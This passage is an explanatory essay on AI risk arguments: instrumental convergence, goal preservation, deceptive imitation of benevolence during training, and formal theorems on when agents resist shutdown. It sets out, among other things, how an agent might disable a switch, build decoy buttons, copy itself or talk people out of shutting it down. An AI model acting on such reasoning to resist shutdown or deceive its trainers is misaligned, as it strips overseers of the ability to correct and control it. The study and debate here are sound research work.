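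The damage also depends on how much power the machine has. If it could move only ten hours away from an even split, it would choose 60 hours of rest and 40 of company, which scores about 49 out of a possible 50 in the third case. People might never notice that its goal was wrong. The same goal would become ruinous only once the machine could move all the hours.

Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested that an AI might learn human values by watching people, asking questions or even scanning brains, instead of people writing those values out by hand. If that works, the complexity of human values is a smaller obstacle, and the remaining problem is getting the AI to act on what it has learned.

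### Understanding what people meant

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore thought the scenario was incoherent. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he discussed the story of an AI that is told to make people happy and forcibly puts them all on a drug. He argued that a machine able to overpower humanity would have to understand people extremely well, so it would surely know that its programmers never meant this and had made a mistake in writing down what they intended. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a related objection in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She found it implausible that a machine could be superintelligent yet lack basic common sense, and doubted that intelligence can be neatly separated from values and emotions.

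The standard reply is in the title of Rob Bensinger's 2013 essay, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. Suppose a machine's utility function counts smiles. The machine may know that its programmers wanted people to be happy, but this knowledge doesn't add a term for happiness to the function. The knowledge does help the machine predict when the programmers will try to stop it. Similarly, biology students learn that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and they still use contraception.

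Anyone who accepts this reply has to give up the stories in which the AI misunderstands an unclear instruction, such as Bengio's climate virus, and keep only those in which it understands the instruction and does something else anyway.

Loosemore also argued that a machine that knows its goal came from a programming mistake, and follows it anyway, is treating one part of its own code as infallible. He thought that a system with this defect would reason badly about other things too, and so would never become superintelligent. Advocates answer that a machine has a reason to correct a false belief about chemistry, because the belief spoils its own plans, but has no such reason to correct an unintended goal that spoils only its programmers' plans.

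If developers could make "do what we meant" the machine's goal, its understanding would help a great deal, because each gain in intelligence would make it better at serving people. So the disagreement is about whether developers can connect a machine's motives to its understanding. Both sides now also argue over what language models show about this.

### What language models learn from people

A language model learns by predicting text, most of which people wrote. To do this well, it has to pick up ideas such as fairness, cruelty and keeping a promise. Developers then train it further to behave as they want. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that the texts express a great diversity of human goals and values, so the paperclip maker, with its one overriding goal, is a poor picture of the resulting AI. It also argues that a mixture of values keeps an intelligence balanced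 and adaptable, so a superintelligence would have no reason to get rid of that mixture.

Optimists add that the hard part may already be over, because the network has a concept of what people want after the first stage of training. The second stage only has to connect that concept to the model's behaviour, which should be much easier than building it from nothing.

But a model that predicts human writing learns to imitate dishonest people as well as kind ones. Its ability to describe kindness is little evidence of which motives it has, or whether it has any. In the second stage of training, an AI that behaves well because it cares gets the same reward as one that behaves well to get through training. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned in 2010 that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it became powerful. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*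 cited the safety researcher Evan Hubinger's argument that pretending may even be easier to learn than a real concern for what people want, in which case training would favour pretending.

Pessimists often support this worry with a counting argument. A huge number of goals would lead an AI to behave well in training, but people would be happy with only a few of them, so training will probably produce one of the others. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would also prove that neural networks can't learn.

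Suppose you train a network to tell cats from dogs and then show it twenty new photographs. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to label them, all compatible with perfect labels on the training photographs, but only one is right. If every way were equally likely, the network would get about half the new photographs right on average and would have less than one chance in a million of a perfect score. Real networks do far better because training strongly favours some solutions over others. To predict what an AI will want, you need to know which goals training favours, and you can't learn that by counting the possible goals.

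Belrose and Pope are right about counting, but their example doesn't show that training favours the goals people want, because the new photographs look much like the old ones. An AI that could overpower everyone would be in a situation its training never included, and several goals that lead to the same behaviour in training might lead to different behaviour there. Researchers have built small systems in which this happens, and those experiments are better evidence than a count of goals. So far, language models have weakened the claim that human values are too complicated for a machine to learn, but they provide much less evidence about what a more powerful machine would do with its knowledge of those values.

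### Why so many goals favour survival and resources

The second half of the case concerns what an AI would do with a bad goal, even a modest one. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced systems would protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their utility functions against change, even if nobody programmed them to. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) notes that he reasoned from microeconomics rather than from guesses about machine psychology.

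Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot that would resist being turned off unless somebody designed it very carefully. Suppose the robot's utility is the number of games it wins, and it expects to win 80% of its next 100. If its owner switches it off now, it wins none of them. If it hides and misses five games, it can expect to win 0.80 × 95 = 76. A robot that maximises its expected wins would therefore hide, even though it has no fear of death and places no value on its own existence.

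For this to work, the robot's model of the world must include the owner, the switch and somewhere to hide. A chess program such as Stockfish considers only positions on a board, so it never compares a plan that involves hiding with one that doesn't, however well it plays.

Bostrom generalised the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things, such as survival, because these would raise the chance of success across a wide range of goals and situations. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests that the machine feels an urge. He pointed out that most people find it useful to file a tax return, though nobody has a drive to do it.

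Bostrom's argument about resources goes further than his argument about survival. He thinks even a machine with a small goal might keep gathering resources after it seemed to have enough, because advanced technology would make matter and energy easy to collect and could turn them into almost anything, including faster computers, backup copies and defences. One spacecraft that could build copies of itself would be enough to start gathering resources from other stars, so even a small benefit might justify the effort. A machine that cared only about what happened on one planet could still use resources from the rest of the galaxy to protect it.

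Bostrom also lists better technology and greater intelligence, with some exceptions. An agent may not need to be clever if it has good advisers, and it may need less intelligence over time, as the young sea squirt does when it attaches itself permanently to a rock and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom's conclusions are firmest for a single superintelligence with no serious competitors, which is a considerable assumption. A latecomer may find that rivals have already taken everything within reach.

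Yudkowsky had described much of this in 2001, under the name "convergent subgoals", and was much less alarmed by it. He thought an AI would want the future to contain something effective that shared its goals, but that this need not be the AI itself, and a stranger from the star Aldebaran with the same goals would do just as well. He also noted that survival isn't useful for every goal. An AI has no reason to survive if its goal is to end its own existence, or if it has permanently achieved a goal that only needs to be achieved once.

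More generally, he wrote that a subgoal gets no "magical powers" from being useful for most other goals. If taking people's atoms would defeat an AI's actual goal, the AI has no reason to take them. He concluded that convergent subgoals were "not a killer problem" for Friendly AI, though they were his main reason for wanting the first superintelligence to be Friendly.

By 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". The philosopher Gallow quotes this passage in *Instrumental Divergence* and contrasts it with Bostrom's more cautious wording. Yudkowsky's 2001 caveats are compatible with his later view. A goal that gives enough weight to people would still override the convergent subgoals, but he was no longer confident that developers would manage to give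 an AI such a goal.

### Gandhi's pill

Goal preservation matters because it would make a mistake in a superintelligence's goals hard to correct. In the standard illustration, from Yudkowsky and colleagues, somebody offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and knows he will kill some if he takes it. He would be content with his new values afterwards, but he is deciding with the values he has now.

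An AI whose goal is to paint cars green resists a change to that goal for the same reason. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the goal may matter even more than survival, since a program can copy itself, and losing one copy matters little if another is pursuing the same goal.

Yudkowsky and colleagues presented goal preservation largely as good news. They argued that an AI that really cared about people would still care after rewriting its own code a million times, so nobody would need to add a separate conscience to restrain it. But they also warned that an AI with the moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. In 2001 Yudkowsky had listed goal preservation among the convergent subgoals to avoid, because he wanted a Friendly AI to be able to improve its understanding of what was good.

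An agent might still change its goals in some cases. It might do so to make others trust it to keep a bargain, or it might delete part of a goal that takes up a lot of memory and will almost never matter. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* describes a paperclip maker that is ordered to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems, and obeys because it works out that obeying will lead to more paperclips.

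Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish between choosing suitable means to an end and choosing the end itself for good reasons, and instrumental convergence is only about means. They argue that an agent that drops a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because any failure comes only after it has dropped the goal.

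A critic in the LessWrong discussion answered with a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. According to the critic, she makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows that her choice will prevent it. The paper had already responded to this objection by arguing that means-rationality doesn't forbid an agent from setting itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have by then. The critic thought this missed the point, because Marian is irrational in neglecting a necessary means to her goal, and keeping the goal is one of those means.

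Much of the disagreement is about which goal an agent uses to judge its future. Another commenter, Petr, imagined a machine that can take one of two actions. Each produces ten paperclips today, but one also changes the machine's goal to making cakes. Suppose the machine will run for thirty days and can make ten paperclips or twenty cakes a day.

| How the machine scores the future | Keep the paperclip goal | Switch to cakes |
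|---|---|---|
| By today's goal throughout | 300 | 10 |
| By whatever goal it has each day | 300 | 590 |

A machine that scores the future by its current goal will refuse a change to that goal, as Gandhi did. If it instead scores each day by the goal it has that day, it will accept the change, and it would do even better by adopting a trivially easy goal. One commenter thought this made the second design strange, and said that nobody had yet found a satisfactory way to describe an AI that is indifferent to changes in its goals.

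Southan said that the paper's argument depended on neither way of scoring. He also conceded a major point, that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it. The paper denies only that dropping one is irrational. The commenter who found the second design strange suggested that people will probably build AIs that judge the future by their present goals. Southan called this plausible but said it was a claim about particular machines. Omohundro and Bostrom had wanted a conclusion about almost any intelligent agent. But the narrower claim would be enough for anyone worried about the machines people actually build.

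### Useful things that aren't worth pursuing

Gallow objects to the instrumental convergence thesis itself. Even if almost any agent would benefit from more resources, it doesn't follow that the agent will try to get them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he isn't trying to become one, because it would take too much time and probably wouldn't work. An AI that wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk by stopping to invent new technology.

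Advocates reply that acquiring resources could have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence than for a person. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. He is right, but the assumption is fairly mild in many cases. If a machine can take over a factory in a second instead of a year, it gives up less of whatever else it could have done with the time.

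Sharadin raises a related objection in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom's argument assumes that acquiring extreme amounts of resources "promotes" almost any goal, and Sharadin asks what that means. The obvious answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some baseline would. If the baseline is doing nothing, this leads to odd results. Suppose a job applicant is certain to get the job unless he pesters the university. Doing nothing would get him the job, but it wouldn't count as promoting his goal, because it can't be more likely to succeed than itself.

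Sharadin prefers to say that an action promotes a goal only compared with a particular alternative. Seizing a steelworks may promote paperclip production compared with sitting idle, but not compared with buying the steel. On this view, the claim that seizing resources promotes almost any goal is incomplete without a specified alternative, and he argues that specifying one doesn't give Bostrom the frightening conclusion Bostrom needs. Sharadin also suspects that any reason an AI had to acquire extreme resources would usually be very weak.

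An advocate could accept all this and still worry about maximisers. A maximiser compares all the available plans, so it doesn't need a general theory of what promotes what. It will seize the steelworks if that plan has the highest expected utility. Sharadin's argument does show that whether it has the highest expected utility must be worked out case by case. The answer may change as the machine becomes more capable, since buying steel is the better plan only while seizing the steelworks is difficult or risky.

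### What a random goal would favour

Gallow also tests the thesis mathematically. If we can't infer anything about an agent's goals from its intelligence, he says, we should treat the goals of an undesigned superintelligence as a random draw from all possible goals. He calls this imaginary machine Sia. Each complete way the world could turn out gets a random score for how much Sia likes it. The scores are independent, have the same average, and are as likely to be a given amount above the average as below it.

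Gallow proves that, in a single choice between two actions, such as seizing the power grid or leaving it alone, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. This is because every set of desires that favours seizing the grid has an equally likely mirror image that favours leaving it alone. With three or more actions, the chances can differ, but each is at least 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of actions. With four actions, each has at least a 12.5% chance of being preferred.

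This conflicts with the intuition that power is useful for almost anything, because Gallow lets Sia care about every detail of the world, including how it gets what it wants. A random set of desires might include a strong dislike of seizing power grids, or of interrupting a calculation to do so.

Gallow finds some biases when one choice leads to another, including a bias towards goal preservation. Suppose a superintelligence, Sia, can keep its desires and then choose between outcomes A and B, or change its desires in a way that guarantees it will choose A. The possible results are A with the old desires, B with the old desires, and A with the new ones. If each is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, Sia will keep its desires two times out of three, because two of the three results require it to. So Gallow partly agrees with Bostrom about goal preservation.

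Sia also tends to favour actions that lead to more choices later. If seizing a workshop would let it choose among ten results, and leaving it alone leads to only one, by the same reasoning Sia seizes the workshop ten times out of eleven. Advocates can use this as strong support for their case, because more resources often mean more options and some of the theorems about shutdown rely on a similar count.

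Gallow warns against treating a preference for options as a desire to survive. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives a round, it gets the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so a Sia with random desires that sticks to its plans will probably choose roulette. He adds that a world without people might offer fewer choices, because other people are always forcing us to make decisions. And even if Sia is more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, both might be unlikely.

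Developers don't choose goals at random, and Gallow grants the assumption only for the sake of argument. He mentions that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing. This could support either side. An AI trained to be considerate might really be considerate, but one trained to finish long projects might want to finish them, and survival and resources are useful for that. His result is a serious problem for any attempt to infer, by logic alone, that an AI will probably kill us because it could want anything. It is much less informative about an AI whose training has given it particular goals.

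### Agents with more than one goal

The examples so far have mostly given the AI one goal. Thorstad (2026) thinks in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this hides a missing step in the argument, because survival may help an agent achieve one of its goals and hinder another. An AI might want both to finish its research and to respect people's wishes, and these goals conflict if people ask it to switch itself off.

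Suppose that refusing to switch off would add 10 points to an AI's research goal and take 30 from its goal of respecting people's wishes. If the AI gives both goals equal weight, refusing lowers its total by 20 points, so it switches itself off. If it gives people's wishes only a quarter of the weight it gives research, refusing raises its total by 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 points, so it stays on. Knowing that survival helps with research therefore isn't enough to predict what the AI will do. You also have to know its other goals and how much weight it gives each one, and the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't include that information.

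Thorstad's second objection is that an argument for existential risk has to show that an AI would resist shutdown even when staying on would lead to catastrophe. A catastrophe would badly damage many goals. An AI that wants to run a successful airline needs passengers, and one that wants people to admire its poetry needs readers. To conclude that such an AI would still resist shutdown, you would have to assume that it places no value on human welfare, or that something else outweighs it. Thorstad calls these strong premises and says that nobody has yet supported them well enough.

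Bostrom argues that an AI whose goal merely makes people useful would cooperate as long as it needed them. If it later expected to do better without them, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn". An AI built to produce steel, for example, would look after steelworkers until it could build robots to replace them. The argument is weaker for goals that include people themselves, such as flying airline passengers or providing poetry to readers, although an AI with such a goal might keep those people in conditions that nobody would choose.

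A pessimist can also point out that a maximiser with many goals still has one utility function, which adds the goals together according to their weights:

$U = w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + \dots + w_nU_n$

Giving a superintelligence many goals protects people only if at least one of those goals is to value people for their own sake, and that goal is specified well enough and given enough weight. The argument therefore still depends on whether training would produce such a goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* also questions the assumption of a single optimiser, since an intelligence with many values may not behave like one.

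The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that alignment will succeed. They expect AIs to form goals that conflict with human ones and to seek power and self-preservation, and they are unimpressed by the record of existing alignment techniques. Thorstad's objection applies mainly to the step from conflicting goals to seeking power and self-preservation. An AI that gave great weight to human welfare would have no reason to seize power to make paperclips, but it might still refuse to switch itself off if it was convinced that people would be better off with it running.

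## Theorems on when an agent resists being switched off

Suppose a machine assigns 10 points to finishing its task and 0 to being off. There is a 30% chance that somebody will switch it off before it finishes. It can remove that risk by disabling the switch, but the time and effort would lower its score by 1 point.

- Leave the switch alone: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7
- Disable the switch: 10 − 1 = 9

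A maximiser disables the switch. For the general rule, let V be the value of finishing, S the value of being off, p the chance of a switch-off and c the cost of disabling the switch. Leaving the switch alone is worth (1 − p)V + pS and disabling it is worth V − c, so the machine disables it when

$p(V - S) > c$

The machine disables the switch when the chance of a switch-off times the value at stake exceeds the points it would lose by disabling it. In the example, 0.3 × 10 is 3, and the machine would lose 1 point. It would leave the switch alone if it would lose more than 3 points by disabling it, or if the chance of a switch-off were below 10%. Higher stakes can defeat both protections. If the task were worth 1,000 points and the machine would still lose 1, even a 0.2% chance of a switch-off would make disabling the switch worthwhile.

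A machine may also prefer being off to carrying on, in which case it has no reason to disable the switch and might press it itself. The informal argument about survival is a reason to expect staying on to serve most goals better, and researchers have tried to turn it into theorems.

### Keeping options open

The best-known theorem is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which uses a standard model called a Markov decision process. In this model, the world is a finite list of states, and the agent's action in each state determines the next state, perhaps with some randomness. A reward function gives every state a number. The agent can always see which state it is in, and an optimal agent acts to collect as much reward as possible over time. Being switched off is a state the agent can never leave.

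In a simple example, an agent can reach ten end states, one of which is "off", and can stay in any of them forever. It is so patient that only the reward in its final state matters. The ten rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, with nothing added for surviving. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so "off" is best one time in ten. An optimal agent avoids it the other nine times.

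The proof works for any ten different rewards, without random draws. They can be assigned to the ten states in 3,628,800 ways, and "off" gets the highest reward in 362,880 of them. In each of those, swapping the reward for "off" with that of another end state produces an assignment where the other state has the highest reward and the agent does better by staying on. The same swap never turns two different assignments into the same one, so the assignments where "off" is best can't be a majority.

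In the theorem, "most reward functions" means most of the possible rearrangements of the numbers in one reward function. Turner and colleagues count how many of these rearrangements favour each choice. They don't count the reward functions that a developer might write.

One application of the result is a position in the video game Pac-Man where the player dies at once by going left but can reach thousands of other outcomes by going elsewhere. Going left is a mistake under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

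"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the "power" of a state as roughly the reward an optimal agent could collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state gets 0.5 on average. An agent that can pick the better of two states gets about 0.67, and one that can pick the best of nine gets 0.9. The off state has little power in this sense because an agent in it has no other states to pick from.

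More power isn't always better, though. In one of the paper's own examples, the agent can go to a junction that leads to any of three end states, or to another that leads to only two of them. The first junction has more power (0.75 against 0.67), but it is a detour for an agent that wants one of those two states, so the second is optimal for two thirds of reward functions.

Turner and colleagues concluded that patient optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would also accumulate resources at everyone else's expense. They also said that their results don't prove that a superintelligence would seek power.

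### Counting sheep

In this theorem, agents tend to avoid "off" only because it is one state among many, and the same would be true of any other single state. Turner and colleagues point out that, by the same reasoning, a robot in a room tends not to stay idle on one particular spot forever.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) bases an objection on this. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and all it does there is something like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 91 states and the rest of the world has nine, the highest of 100 independently drawn rewards will be in Dreamland 91% of the time, so most optimal agents would go there and stay.

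If that is right, designers have an easy fix. But it seems clear to me, as a matter of common sense, that an intelligent agent would notice that the dream states are all much the same and value them about equally. If so, counting states is a poor guide to what the agent would do, and the nine-to-one result against "off" also gives us little reason to expect it to resist being switched off.

An advocate can still argue that an agent that considers more than the labels will find that, for most goals, it could achieve nothing while switched off. This is reasonable, but it repeats the informal argument, and the theorem adds no support for it.

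Thorstad also doubts that rearranging rewards tells us much about any actual agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped he would be a robber, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became one. If he could also blackmail or murder her, a crime would have the highest value in three quarters of the possible arrangements instead of half, yet he would be no more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, noting that they count every arrangement equally, while designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

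An agent can keep its options open without taking over. An agent that wants to save the whales would also want to remain able to save them, as Thorstad says, and this kind of power-seeking might be welcome. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that agents tend to seek power, but argues that in many situations no option clearly offers more power than another, so the idea doesn't help predict what the agent will do. The idea is more useful for prediction when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which is the case that pessimists worry about.

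Turner later criticised part of this work because he came to think that optimal behaviour is a misleading picture of the systems people train. Developers use reward to shape a network, but the resulting network need not be trying to collect reward. He still thinks the theorems are informative about a system that plans using its own goals, though those goals may differ from the reward function its developers wrote. One defence of the original approach is that some training algorithms provably converge on optimal behaviour if they run for long enough, so anyone whose design would be dangerous once optimal should be able to explain why training will stop at a safer point.

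*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It requires only that the agent be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its goal can change its choice. Suppose an agent in the ten-state world picks the best end state 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the ten at random. With randomly drawn rewards, it ends up off 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 10% = 10% of the time, as often as an optimal agent. A machine that always switched off on request, whatever its goal, would not be retargetable. The result covers many more kinds of agent, but it is still a count of possible goals and doesn't show which ones training would produce.

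### Goals that fit the training equally well

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for training in the theorem. They counted only the goals that would have led to the behaviour the agent learned in training, rather than every possible goal.

They illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the end of the level. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end of the level therefore both fit the training perfectly, and they lead to different behavior only when somebody moves the coin.

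Suppose a trained agent meets a new situation in which it can switch off or carry on. The rewards a goal gives to states that never came up in training don't affect how well that goal fits the training. One goal that fits might give "off" a reward of 12 and an unfamiliar room a reward of 1. The agent collects the reward for "off" only once but can collect the reward for the room at every step. If it values each step at 90% of the one before, the room is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10, so it switches off. If the two rewards are swapped, "off" is worth 1 and the room is worth 120, so the agent stays on. The new goal fits the training exactly as well as the old one.

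With nine such rooms, each goal that favours "off" has nine partners that don't, so at least 90% of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With n rooms, the share is at least n/(n + 1). The true share can be much higher because the agent collects the reward for "off" only once. If there is a single room and both rewards are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the agent chooses "off" only 5% of the time, though the theorem guarantees only that the figure is at most 50%.

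The proof needs several assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list themselves:

- The agent learns a goal in training, and every goal that fits the training is equally likely.
- The agent cares enough about later rewards for repeated visits to add up.
- No reward is negative.
- Nothing the agent can reach from the new situation appeared in its training.
- There are finitely many states and actions.

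The ban on negative rewards matters because an agent that expects only penalties has good reason to prefer switching off, and swapping the penalties need not change that preference. Suppose "off" has a reward of −1 and the room has a reward of −2. Staying in the room gives the agent a total reward of −20, so it prefers to switch off. After the swap, switching off gives −2 and staying gives −10, so the agent still prefers to switch off.

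Thorstad disputes the assumption that all the goals are equally likely. Suppose you come across somebody's pet albino snake, unattended. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. You have never faced this choice, but you will almost certainly walk away, because you learned from other cases that stealing is wrong. Thinking of more bad things to do with the snake hardly changes how likely you are to walk away. If every goal that fitted your past were equally likely, your chance of walking away would be at most one half, and it would fall with each new option.

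AI systems learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases. A model that won't help steal a garden snake is unlikely to help steal an albino one. A model's behaviour in new cases isn't random just because many behaviours would be consistent with its training. Likewise, a network trained to tell cats from dogs doesn't label new photographs at random, even though any labels for them would be consistent with the old ones.

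CoinRun supports Thorstad on this point. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end of the level, as it had learned to, rather than wandering as if unfamiliar states had random rewards. But it should have learned to get the coin. Similarly, an AI trained to finish long projects might learn to respect people's instructions and apply that to an unfamiliar shutdown request, or it might learn to get past whatever interrupts its work and apply that instead. Thorstad's objection removes the reason for thinking that resistance is 90% likely, but it gives no reason to think that resistance is rare. He accepts that current training may include too few shutdown requests, and that adding more would probably make systems safer.

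### Six conditions

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks what an agent will do if it prefers to stay on. He doesn't count goals or assume that the agent is a maximiser. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

In his model the agent has three choices. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. These choices change the probability that the button gets pressed and nothing else. Thornley assumes that the agent meets six conditions:

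1. Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
2. It thinks at least one step ahead, predicting what it would do next and taking that into account.
3. It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.
4. If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind if some probability moves from one to the other.
5. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
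6. If it prefers one prospect to another, it prefers a higher chance of the one it prefers.

Under these conditions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to get it pressed if it has the opposite preference.

The proof relies on the agent not caring about tampering as such. Being shut down after tampering is therefore no worse for it than being shut down without tampering, and the same goes for staying on, so its choices differ only in the probability of shutdown. Suppose that probability is 30% if it leaves the button alone, 20% if it tries to prevent the pressing and 90% if it tries to cause it. An agent that wants to stay on will try to prevent the pressing. It would do so even to lower the probability from 30% to 29%, because tampering itself has no downside in this model.

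An agent could escape this result by having no preference about when it shuts down. Thornley's second theorem suggests that a useful agent would rarely lack such a preference. Imagine an agent that can discover between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when two lives are equally long. Suppose it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with two. Then it must prefer a long life with three facts to the short life with three. In general, the agent can be indifferent between any given short life and at most one long life, so it can be indifferent about at most six of the 36 pairs of a short and a long life.

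This theorem also assumes completeness, which means that the agent can compare any two prospects. Without completeness, an agent might have no preference between a short life and a long one, even after you added a fact to one of them. For this reason, Thornley has since tried to build agents that lack completeness.

His third theorem drops the assumption that the agent can tamper with the button without giving anything up. An agent is patient if it will give up something now for more later. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, which doesn't take extreme patience. If it expects to be shut down after today, and could prevent this by spending the whole day on the button, it will give up today's 50 facts to get tomorrow's 101. A less patient agent would sacrifice less to keep the button unpressed, but it would also be worse at any project that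 takes time to produce results.

Thornley treats the theorems as a checklist for designers, who can be sure that an agent won't tamper with the shutdown button only if they are sure that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. He looked for a condition that an agent could violate while remaining both useful and under control, and found no clear case. For instance, an agent that can't think one step ahead would be safe, but only because it couldn't do anything useful.

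### Asking the dog to drop it

Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anybody has asked it to do anything, but that the case that matters is when people have asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which picked something up on a walk and dropped it when he told it to. The dog would rather eat what it finds than not eat it, but once he has asked, it would rather drop it.

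A shutdown request can change an agent's beliefs, because the people making it probably have a reason. If a request leads the machine with the 10-point task to think there is a 20% chance that carrying on would cause a disaster, which it values at −100, then carrying on is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12, while being off is still worth 0. The machine then has no reason to disable the switch and some reason to help with the shutdown.

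A request can also matter to an agent's preferences. If the agent cares about people's wishes, it won't be indifferent between histories in which it did and didn't tamper with the button after they asked it to stop. It then breaks Thornley's condition about tampering, so the theorem no longer applies to it. The change in beliefs works even if the agent meets all six conditions, because it changes which outcome the agent prefers. The off-switch game, a model in which a machine learns what people want from whether they switch it off, also relies on a change in beliefs.

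But a request also makes a switch-off more likely, which gives the machine more reason to disable the switch. Suppose the request raises the chance from 30% to 90% and gives the machine no information about possible harm. Leaving the switch alone is now worth only 1 point, while disabling it is still worth 9. If the machine's objective subtracts 5 points for disobeying people, disabling the switch is worth 4, so the machine will still do it. The penalty would have to be more than 8 points to stop it.

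The disaster also has to be bad by the machine's own standards, and a paperclip maker would place no weight on people's suffering. Thorstad again answers that anyone who expects such agents needs to argue for them. He thinks failing to do everything people want is very different from causing a catastrophe after they have emphatically asked you to stop. His dog doesn't always obey him either, he writes, but "he will not eat me". The example favours his case, because people have bred dogs for thousands of years to live with humans.

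### Why Thornley doesn't trust training

The obvious remedy is to train the agent not to tamper with the button. Developers could put it in situations where it can block people's access to the button, and give it less reward whenever it does. After enough training, it would let people reach the button every time. Thornley thinks this training may help, but he gives two reasons why it can't provide real assurance.

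An agent's aversion to tampering with its shutdown button might be too narrow. A capable agent could hide behaviour that people would object to, talk them out of pressing the button, threaten them, build a decoy button, get another agent to block the real one, or make a copy of itself that ignores it. Developers could train against each of these methods, but the agent might learn to avoid only those. "Tampering with the button" has no simple definition, and nobody can yet look inside a network and confirm that it has learned the general idea. A patient agent might also put a lot of effort into finding a method its developers missed.

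The aversion might also be too weak. Suppose training gives the machine from the opening example an aversion to tampering worth 20 points. With a 30% chance of a switch-off and a task worth 10, tampering would gain it 3 points and lose it 21, so it doesn't tamper. If it later gets a task worth 100, tampering would gain it 30 points and still lose it only 21, so it tampers. Developers would have seen only good behaviour in training because no task there was valuable enough to make tampering worthwhile.

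Thorstad replies that developers need to train this aversion only if the agent is otherwise inclined to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. An agent with a reasonable regard for people wouldn't need separate training about decoy buttons. Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Thornley wants developers to be confident that a powerful agent will shut down, and points out that they currently have no way to be. Thorstad wants a positive reason to expect the agent to resist when the stakes are catastrophic, and finds none in the theorems. These positions are compatible, since a cautious developer could agree with Thorstad about the theorems and still want the assurance Thornley is asking for.

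### Optimal agents and trained ones

An optimal agent would resist being switched off whenever the value at stake, the chance of a switch-off and the loss from resisting satisfy the inequality at the start. This follows from certain goals and assumptions, so no experiment could refute it. The prediction that the systems we train will resist is about particular machines, and it could be false even though every theorem is true.

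Thornley's example of a machine that doesn't resist is MuZero, a game-playing AI from DeepMind. Like Stockfish, it has no option to disable a switch, so the inequality doesn't apply. AI companies are now trying to build agents that understand the wider world and can act in it, and these could have that option. Whether such an agent would use it depends on the goals it learned in training, which the theorems have to assume.

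Turner, the lead author of the best-known theorem in the field, has since written that he sees no good evidence that future language models would become an existential risk without somebody setting them a large-scale task. This leaves open what would happen if somebody did.

An agent could also resist being switched off without meeting the conditions of the theorems. A system that is far from optimal, with no consistent preferences and no plan for the future, would break several of Thornley's conditions, but it might still have learned to work around anything that interrupts a task, including an attempt to shut it down.

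## Designs meant to make an agent accept being switched off

Shutting down on request is only part of what researchers want from an advanced agent. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four requirements. A corrigible system must:

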